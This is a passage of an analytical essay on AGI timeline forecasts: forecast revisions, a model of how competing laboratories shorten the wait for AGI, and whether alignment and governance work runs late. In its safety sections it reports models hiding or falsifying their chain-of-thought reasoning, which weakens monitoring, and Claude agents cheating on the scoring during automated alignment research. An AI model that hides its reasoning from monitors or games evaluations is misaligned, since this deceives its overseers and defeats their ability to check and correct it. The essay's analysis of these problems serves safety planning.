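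By this rough test, Kokotajlo's April 2025 median looked slightly too early in February 2026 and about right or too late by August. Lifland's looked far too late both times. But the test assumes a constant pace, and Lifland could have expected 2025 to go almost as fast as the scenario and later years to slow down. He and Kokotajlo did expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly. At 65% of the scenario's pace, coding would be automated in late 2027, but allowing for slower growth moved that date to mid-2028.

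### The forecasts move earlier again

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project had found that the time horizon was doubling about every 4 or 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5 as it had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast earlier by 4 × log₂(3), or about six months.

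By August the group had a second way to forecast coding, which didn't rely on time horizons. It starts with uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 is no help at all, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20:

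wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That points to May 2028, but people disagree about how much AI helps now. Anthropic's employees estimate a factor of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

A third method, which extrapolates revenue, gave dates similar to those from the other two. Kokotajlo saw this agreement as a reason for more confidence, and set his forecast one month earlier than the model's. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit what they already believed.

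Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, adjusted the model's forecast for the first time. The model put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, mainly because its forecast seemed too confident. Some of Halstead's evidence pointed to earlier dates, including higher expected spending on AI and early test results on how well AI chooses experiments. Unknown unknowns pointed to later dates, as did the possibility that unreliable or misaligned AI would hold back automation.

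Halstead also allowed for unknown steps between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts, giving a 25% chance that they would make this stage last at least six months. The group had recently found one such step. Its model had let software improvements take effect without allowing time to train a new AI that used them. Leaving out a necessary step is a typical planning mistake, and correcting it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

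Three months later, the model turned out to be wrong in the opposite direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had placed five months later. That is a delay factor of about 0.8. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance in August. Moving the forecast later would have lowered that chance further.

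The biggest correction in December 2025 had added two years on the assumption that AI would help less with research. The new evidence concerns that assumption. The group looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will match top experts in every field before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

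The new date is based on several calculations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Keeping only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate gives February 2027, or a later date if the simulations must also match the much smaller effect AI was having in May.

Others think the forecasters have moved too far. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research and provides no evidence about how quickly that would lead to AI that matches experts in every field. Companies might still struggle to collect training data for other kinds of work. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, and warns that small changes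 in the rate of acceleration can move the date dramatically. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons are more than 110 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. By that measure the scenario is far ahead of reality, although METR's estimate from the same month put it five months behind.

### Which arrival dates would justify the extra time?

Lifland's first adjustment moved the model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to mid-2030. This will have made the forecast more accurate if the coder arrives after autumn 2029, the midpoint, and less accurate if it arrives earlier. For the second adjustment, to the date for an AI that can replace all of a company's researchers, the midpoint is autumn 2031. Such an AI could presumably replace the company's programmers too, so if one arrives in 2027, both of the model's original dates were too late and the added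 time made them less accurate.

Even the arrival of the Automated Coder by mid-2027 wouldn't prove that adding time was unreasonable, since Lifland gave that a 10% chance in December 2025. His two adjustments also aren't independent tests, because he made both for similar reasons and both models relied on METR's trend.

Lifland had also tried a broader correction before *AI 2027*. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased towards short timelines, or joined the field because they already had them. He moved it to about 2050 in July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. By April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031.

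## Do many competing laboratories offset each other's delays?

AGI arrives when the first laboratory succeeds, so its date depends on the earliest finish rather than the typical one. Moving a forecast later because one company will probably miss its schedule overlooks the other companies trying to build it. If five laboratories each plan to take four years and most need eight, one might still finish in five. This may partly explain why company leaders' dates have tended to be too early, while AI as a whole has often advanced faster than outsiders forecast.

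The argument applies only to AGI's first appearance. AI won't do most paid work until thousands of employers adopt it, and one fast employer doesn't make up for the slow ones.

### The earliest of several finishes

Suppose N laboratories each have a chance F(t) of finishing by time t, and their delays are independent. The chance that none has finished by then is (1 − F(t))ᴺ. The first finish has its median where this equals one half, which gives

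F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(1/N)

If five laboratories each have a 13% chance of finishing by a given date, there is about an even chance that at least one will.

Turning this into a number of years takes an assumption about how finishing times vary. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It rules out negative times and leaves room for very long ones. If each laboratory has a median of m and its log time has a standard deviation of s, then

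median of the first finish = m × exp(s × z)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share 1 − 0.5^(1/N) of the outcomes below it. For five laboratories, z is −1.13. If each laboratory's median time is twice the planned time and s is 0.5, each has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 1.2 and 3.3 times as long as planned. The first to finish takes 2 × exp(0.5 × −1.13), or about 1.14, times the planned time. On a four-year plan, a typical laboratory takes eight years, but AGI arrives after about four and a half.

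The benefit grows as the work becomes less predictable. When s is 0.2, the first of five laboratories finishes in 1.6 times the planned time, but when s is 1, it finishes in 0.65 times. Competition should therefore help most with uncertain research and least with routine construction.

The effect also depends on how evenly matched the laboratories are. If one has a median of twice the plan and the other four have medians of three times the plan, the first finish comes at about 1.51 times the plan. That is almost the same as with two equal laboratories, so counting every company that says it is building AGI would exaggerate the effect.

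### When the same problem delays everyone

The calculation so far assumes that the laboratories' delays are independent. But the laboratories buy chips from a few suppliers and use similar methods, so one obstacle could delay all of them. Suppose the log finishing times of any two laboratories have a correlation, ρ, of 0.8. In the simplest model, 80% of the variance then comes from shared causes and 20% from causes specific to each laboratory.

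The first laboratory to finish benefits from its own good luck, but competition doesn't reduce the delays that all laboratories share. The individual part has a standard deviation of only s × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 × √0.2, or 0.22. Replacing s with this value gives an approximate answer of 1.55 times the plan, and an exact calculation gives 1.54. The four-year plan now takes a little over six years.

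| Number of equal laboratories | First finish, independent delays | First finish, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 × plan | 2.00 × plan |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

If delays are independent, ten laboratories are enough for at least one to finish ahead of plan. If delays have a correlation of 0.8, it would take several hundred. A single laboratory has an 8% chance of building AGI within the planned time. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is 35% if their delays are independent, but 18% if the correlation is 0.8.

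Five causes of delay could affect most laboratories at once:

| Shared cause | Why it affects them all | Who might partly escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Everyone needs the same kinds of factories and grid connections | Companies that design their own chips |
| Data | They have already trained on much of the same public text | A company whose customers generate useful records of long tasks |
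| Capital | Investors could lose confidence in the whole industry | Companies with large profits from other businesses |
| A missing idea | Their systems may all lack the same ability | A laboratory already working on a different approach |
| Regulation | One law can bind every company in a country | Laboratories elsewhere |

The chip supply has already become a tighter limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Funding has continued so far. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings this year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Spending on that scale makes every laboratory vulnerable if investors change their minds.

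Leading models also seem to share a gap in ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The best models handled coding and data analysis fairly well, but all of them fell short on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments. Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for its employees. Since no company's models did well at open-ended work, whatever is holding them back is probably common to all of them.

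### How often does the lead change?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI used it to identify the leading model at each date since GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Another 17 models then took the lead in turn up to June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

This overstates how often one company overtakes another, because a company's new model often replaces its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 194 days before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them. Some changes were also too small to be statistically significant. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all led at some point, and in November 2025 Google took the lead from OpenAI and lost it just over three weeks later.

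The leading companies' scores were close for most of 2026. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just behind the 161.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at 169, with Google at 166. Anthropic then took a five-point lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals about four months of progress at that rate. The leading companies were also close on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that four companies were within 25 points of one another in March. At the widest gap among the four, voters would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time.

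Chinese laboratories are further back. No Chinese model has led the index since 2023, and Epoch AI puts their average lag at seven months, with a range of four to 14. These comparisons mostly cover released models, so an unreleased one could give a company a longer lead than outsiders can see.

Gaps this small could mean that the laboratories' delays are highly correlated. They could also arise because companies copy each other, which has a very different effect on the date of AGI. In the example with a four-year plan and five laboratories, the median date for the second finish is about 1.7 years after the median for the first if the laboratories are independent, and a year after it if the correlation is 0.8. If correlation alone explained gaps of a few months, it would have to be much closer to 1, and competition would then offset almost none of the delay.

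### Copying makes the leader faster too

Suppose AGI takes two steps. Laboratory A needs one year for the first and three for the second, and Laboratory B needs three years and then one. Alone, each takes four years. If B can copy A's first step immediately, B finishes the second step at the end of year two. If copying takes six months, B finishes after two and a half years. Copying keeps the laboratories close together, as shared delays would, but AGI arrives earlier than either would have reached it alone.

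Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, is one method that spread between laboratories. OpenAI introduced it with o1 in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several laboratories produced their own versions within months, some using several times less computing power to train them. Epoch AI found that on some science and mathematics tests, the method improved scores as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training computation would have. A rival that had not thought of it was therefore only months behind.

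According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, in each era of language models one laboratory jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes. Researchers also take methods with them when they change employers. Outside language models, a small academic team came close within seven months to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, despite having limited public information.

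Not every laboratory that copies a leader could reach AGI first. Some companies train models on the outputs of a stronger one, often called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this can reduce the computing power they need several-fold, but it mainly helps them catch up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and most of a laboratory's computing budget goes on experiments. Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. For now, two to five contenders is a more realistic estimate than ten or twenty.

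### Laboratories that stalled

Meta is the clearest case of one company's troubles having little effect on the frontier. Its engineers struggled to improve Llama 4 Behemoth, planned as its largest model, and repeatedly postponed it, according to The Next Web (2026). By February 2026, Meta's best released model was more than a year and a half behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. In March, Reuters reported that Meta had delayed its next model, Avocado, until at least May, in a year when it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital projects. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* adds that Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini.

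Between April 2025 and March 2026, the highest score on the index rose from about 147 to 158 without any contribution from Meta. Meta then recovered quickly. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Kahn (2026) described as competitive with the leading models on many tasks but not ahead of them overall. Muse Spark roughly matched the score of OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

Google also fell behind for part of 2026. It was near the top in February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155, but didn't come that close again until October. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the highest score to 169.

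Competing laboratories don't always offset each other's delays. For almost a year after GPT-4's release, no company, including OpenAI, released a model with a higher score. Other companies were trying to catch up throughout, but too few were close enough to surpass GPT-4 when OpenAI didn't.

A delay at the leading laboratory postpones the arrival of AGI by the length of the delay or by the laboratory's lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. If the lead is four months, a six-week delay postpones AGI by the full six weeks, but a two-year delay postpones it by only four months. Anthropic chose a short delay in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that American frontier companies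 are "rarely more than a few months apart". Rivals can thus limit the effect of a long delay at the leading company, but they may not offset a short one at all.

The same rule limits how much one country's regulations can delay AGI. Chinese laboratories lag American ones by about seven months on average, which suggests that a law holding back every American laboratory would delay AGI by about that long. The delay could be longer, because Chinese laboratories that learn from American models would have less to copy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly argues that a slowdown lasting many years would probably need international agreement.

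### Do the laboratories all depend on the same approach?

The leading companies all train very large language models and then improve them by trial and error. If that approach can't lead to AGI, having five companies pursue it instead of one won't help. One reply, described by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, is that the companies are content to make their models larger for now but could all switch to searching for new ideas if that stopped working.

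They probably would switch, but the time already lost would be a shared delay. After that, competition should help more than before, because the search for an unknown idea is very unpredictable and the companies might try different things. Their models already have somewhat different strengths. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found it ahead of Anthropic's best model in mathematics but behind it in programming. Those differences are small compared with the difference between language models and a truly new approach, so it is still safer to assume that any delay caused by a missing idea would be highly correlated across companies.

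### Competition also divides chips and staff

Five laboratories that share a fixed supply of chips and researchers will each progress more slowly than one laboratory with the whole supply. They also repeat each other's failed experiments, since companies seldom publish those. In the earlier example, the first of five independent laboratories finishes at 1.14 times the planned time, compared with 2 times for any one of them. A merged laboratory would therefore have to take 43% less time than a single competitor to match the first finisher. With a correlation of 0.8 between laboratories, it would need to take only 23% less. That seems quite possible for a company with five times the chips, although merging would also reduce some of the variety in what researchers try.

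The supply of chips isn't fixed, however. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI, and fear of falling behind is presumably one reason. A company with no rivals wouldn't have to share the chips, but it might order far fewer. Nobody has measured whether the extra supply outweighs the loss from dividing it among rivals, so it would be wrong to treat competition as a pure gain.

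### Counting the first finisher only once

Forecasts based on the best models' results already account for competition between laboratories. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year follows the highest score at each date, whichever company achieved it, and METR's trend in time horizons also follows the best models. Both trends therefore leave out Meta's bad year but include the ordinary delays of the companies that led. Someone who extends either trend and then moves the date earlier because there are many laboratories counts the competition twice.

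A forecast based on one company's plan does need the adjustment. Here is what the example's assumptions would imply for OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028:

| Assumption | Months from September 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meets its target | 18 | March 2028 |
| OpenAI takes twice as long | 36 | September 2029 |
| First of five laboratories, correlation of 0.8 | 28 | around the end of 2028 |
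| First of five laboratories, independent delays | 21 | around May 2028 |

The last two rows assume that four other companies have plans as ambitious as OpenAI's. If OpenAI's plan is the most ambitious, its rivals will offset less of its delay. In the example with four slower laboratories, the first finish comes around the end of 2028 even when the delays are independent.

A trend forecast needs adjusting only if competition among the laboratories changes. Suppose mergers or bankruptcies reduced five equal laboratories to two. In the model, the wait for the first laboratory to finish would be about a third longer if their delays were independent (1.52 ÷ 1.14), and about 14% longer if the delays had a correlation of 0.8 (1.76 ÷ 1.54).

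## Do alignment research and governance also take longer than planned?

Competition can bring AGI forward, but it does less to speed up the work of making AGI safe. That work includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, and governance, meaning the laws, technical standards and company rules for AI. Like AGI development, it consists of hard projects planned by the people doing them. A forecaster who predicts a later date for AGI because projects run late should, to be consistent, expect safety work to finish later too.

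For safety, the gap between the two dates matters more than either date. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in six years and safety readiness in five. Readiness here means that developers can show an AGI is safe enough to run, and that governments can enforce rules on it. Here is what a delay factor of 1.5 does to the gap:

| Delay factor of 1.5 applied to | AGI | Readiness | Gap | Chance that readiness comes after AGI |
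|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year early | 40% |
| Both | 9 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 years early | 40% |
| AGI alone | 9 years | 5 years | 4 years early | 20% |
| Readiness alone | 6 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 years late | 62% |

The last column assumes that the dates are medians of lognormal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log time, and that the two delays are independent. Even with the spare year in the first row, the chance of being late is 40%.

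If readiness is due before AGI, multiplying both dates by the same factor widens the gap but keeps that order. Delaying only AGI is inconsistent, and it turns one spare year into four even though nobody has found a quicker way to do the safety work. Readiness comes too late if its delay factor is more than 1.2 times AGI's (6 ÷ 5), which is a fairly small difference.

### Why the delay might fall on safety alone

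The last row is the right correction if the AGI forecast extends a trend and the safety forecast adds up steps, although it may look like special pleading. A trend such as METR's already includes past delays. There is no comparable series for progress toward proving that a model is honest or running an effective inspection agency, so forecasters have to list the remaining steps. Researchers must find a method, test it on a large model and persuade outsiders that it works. Then somebody has to write it into a standard that an agency has the staff to enforce.

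Having more laboratories also tends to bring AGI sooner and delay safety, because AGI needs only one laboratory to succeed, while safety needs every laboratory that reaches AGI to be ready. If five laboratories each have an independent 80% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Laboratories can improve those odds by copying each other's safety methods, but they can also take business that a more cautious rival turns down. For example, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in a dispute over safety limits, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

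In the first year of Steinhardt's forecasting contest, AI fell short of the forecasts on only one test, robustness, which was the closest to measuring safety rather than capabilities. The test uses small altered pictures, so it is weak evidence about aligning language models, but the result is what we would expect from the last row.

### Superalignment and the 2027 interpretability goal

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike gave a new team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To trust that AI, the team would first need a training method that worked on tasks too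 hard for humans to judge. It would then search the trained model for bad behaviour, and test whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Sutskever and Leike called the goal incredibly ambitious and didn't guarantee success.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years and just after both leaders left. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the 20% pledge. Five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's account and said that access to computing power got worse after the board, with Sutskever's vote, tried and failed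 to remove Altman.

A cancelled project has no delay factor, so it is more like the 40% of textbook teams that, as Fox recalled, never finished. The team's known troubles came more from the company's priorities and a boardroom fight than from the research, but planners leave out such events, and the outside view is supposed to cover them. Other researchers could still meet the July 2027 deadline. But in September 2026, with ten months to go, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

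Anthropic set a different goal for 2027, which Amodei described in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The company wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, to "reliably detect most model problems" by that year. His forecast was more cautious. He would bet strongly that, on the field's current trajectory, a reliable "MRI for AI" able to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

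The 2027 goal resembles a plan, while the longer forecast is closer to a trend. If "by 2027" means the end of that year, the goal was a little under three years away. If it overran by the same factor as the students' theses, 1.6, it would be met in 2029, near the early end of Amodei's own range. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Reaching a billion would take about five doublings, and a list of concepts still wouldn't show which of them make a model dangerous.

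Amodei thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, a full MRI for AI could come three to nine years too late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* draws a similar contrast, using *AI 2027* for the date of human-level AI. Both comparisons exaggerate the expected gap because they pair a range of dates for interpretability with an early date for AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland both had later median dates for AGI, and Lifland's falls inside Amodei's range for interpretability. Amodei also stressed that partial progress counts. In one experiment, Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and asked several teams to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

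### The postponed duties in the EU AI Act

Governance has a clearer example of a missed date. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was meant to impose duties on "high-risk" AI in two stages. In July 2026, days before the first stage was due to begin, the EU postponed both. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, gives the length of each delay.

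| High-risk AI | Original start | New start | Months from entry into force | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including some biometric systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 40 instead of 24 | 1.7 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 48 instead of 36 | 1.3 |

The delay factors are close to the thesis students' factor of 1.6, and they would rise if the EU postponed the duties again. The duties originally due sooner were postponed by 16 months and the later ones by 12, so no single multiplier or fixed number of years fits both delays.

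Legislators chose the new dates because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the law. Companies can't meet a standard until it is finished, so this was an ordinary project delay, even though it ended in a deliberate decision.

The case has little to do with AGI itself, since the postponed duties deal with problems such as bias and poor accuracy in particular uses. The EU also left existing rules in force unchanged and added new bans, including one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. But the case does show how long it can take to turn an agreed law into working rules. The EU could move its own deadline when the standards were late, but it has far less control over when AGI arrives.

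### How ready are the laboratories now?

Some of the people closest to the strongest models think safety is already behind. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

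OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It cited the pre-training delay it had already accepted.

Anonymous sources can't show how many employees share these doubts, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But senior people have made similar statements publicly. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, as saying that companies have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and that more senior employees are more concerned.

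*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI has mainly checked whether its alignment methods work by monitoring the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. OpenAI avoids training that text directly, so that a model has no incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reported that this monitoring is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

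Safety worries have already slowed a release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI held back its Astra model in August after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The same week, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report.

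All of this is evidence that safety lags behind capability, but not necessarily evidence of the planning fallacy. Safety researchers could have forecast their own progress perfectly and still be behind if, like most outside forecasters, they underestimated how fast AI would advance.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

The best argument against expecting safety to finish late is that AI can speed up safety research too. In 2026 Anthropic tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one. It is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI smarter than they are. Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

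share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's full potential − teacher's score)

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. According to The Decoder, nine agents each had their own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared their findings in a forum.

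The result is impressive but narrow. The student and teacher models were both small, and The Decoder reported in its headline that the gains vanished in production. Agents that try hundreds of ideas against one score can find methods that work on that test and little else. Anthropic acknowledges in its technical account that the agents also cheated on the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. It concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

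In August, Anthropic extended the approach to better-known failures such as deception, flattery and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Claude trained models on its own to do better on public benchmarks for these problems. Anthropic cautioned that success in alignment research is extremely hard to measure. A model that scores well on a deception test might be honest, or it might just have learned to pass the test.

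Even real help from AI may not close the gap, because AI also speeds up capability research. In the earlier case, AGI is six years away and readiness is 7.5 years away. If AI starts to help in three years, three years of capability work and 4.5 years of safety work will remain at that point.

| What AI makes 1.5 times as fast after year three | AGI | Readiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 years late |
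| Safety work only | 6 years | 6 years | none |
| Both kinds of work | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year late |
| Capability work and half of the safety work | 5 years | 6.75 years | 1.75 years late |

If AI speeds up capability and safety work equally, the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear. In the last row, AI can't speed up half of the safety work (designing evaluations and persuading outsiders), and safety ends up further behind than it would with no AI help on either side. That row seems closest to the present situation. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up capability work at Anthropic, and nobody has published a similar estimate for alignment.

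OpenAI's approach also links the two dates, because the company intends to use its planned automated AI researcher for alignment work. If the last part of the safety work can begin only when such a system exists, a delay in building the system also delays readiness. A three-year delay to AGI would then give researchers three more years for early preparations but no more time for the final stage.

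Some safety methods improve along with AI. Pachocki points out that training on human feedback was an advance in alignment and the key to the first AI assistants, and that chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. He judged GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But more capable models have also made chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable, so a forecaster can't assume that safety will improve with each new generation of AI.

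### What if the laboratories wait?

So far the example has treated the AGI date as fixed. If every laboratory refuses to build AGI until it is safe, AGI arrives on the later of the two dates, which here means readiness at 7.5 years rather than feasibility at six. The planning fallacy can therefore delay AGI indirectly, because people underestimate the safety work and the laboratories then wait for it. A calendar forecast of AGI should include this delay unless, like the AI Futures Project's, it leaves out deliberate slowdowns.

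How long AGI is delayed depends on who waits. If the leading laboratory waits alone and has a four-month lead, AGI arrives four months later and readiness is still 14 months late. If every American laboratory waits and Chinese ones are seven months behind, readiness is 11 months late. Amodei proposed widening the American lead over China to one or two years by restricting chip exports to China, then using some of that time for interpretability. In the example, only the two-year lead would be long enough.

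Pachocki wants the laboratories to wait together. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes his November proposal for limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading developer to agree. Meanwhile, OpenAI is still accelerating. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the day in September when Pachocki called for a slowdown, the company reported that its agents were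 doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday.

Waiting also has safety risks. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence, for example to secure computer systems against other AIs. He still favours slowing down when developers aren't confident that their models are safe.

Governments could impose a pause faster than the AI Act's history suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* quotes Amodei complaining in June 2026 that AI was moving at a "lightning pace" while policy was "moving very slowly". But Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) shows that the US government was already deciding case by case that month who could access the most advanced models. Investors and executives objected that they wanted clear rules, and one founder warned that laboratories might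 game any benchmark the rules relied on. The EU also moved quickly when it had to, and its postponement took effect six days before the original deadline. A government can order a halt much faster than it can train inspectors to judge when the halt should end, so a pause that begins suddenly could last a long time.

The possibility that everyone waits mainly affects the late end of an AGI forecast. In the example, if the chance of that is 30%, there is a 70% chance of AGI in six years and a 30% chance of AGI in 7.5 years or more. Unless a general pause is more likely than not, the median stays at six years however long the pause lasts.

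## How much does a later median reduce the chance of early AGI, and what follows for safety planning?

Delays in safety work do the most harm if AGI comes early, so people planning that work need to know the chance of early arrival more than the median. Doubling the median can cut that chance to a quarter or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how the spread of the forecast changes.

Suppose a timeline is lognormal, like the finishing times in the earlier examples. If m is the median wait in years and s is the standard deviation of the wait's logarithm, then

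chance of arrival within t years = Φ((ln t − ln m) ÷ s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With a median of 5 years and an s of 0.9, there is about a two-thirds chance that AGI takes between 2 and 12 years. For arrival within two years, (ln 2 − ln 5) ÷ 0.9 is −1.02, and Φ(−1.02) is about 15%. Here is what three corrections do to that forecast:

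| Forecast | Median | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (s = 0.9) | 5 years | 15% | 50% | 78% | 98% |
| Every wait doubled (s = 0.9) | 10 years | 4% | 22% | 50% | 89% |
| Median doubled, range widened (s = 1.5) | 10 years | 14% | 32% | 50% | 77% |
| Three years added to every wait | 8 years | 0% | 15% | 65% | 97% |

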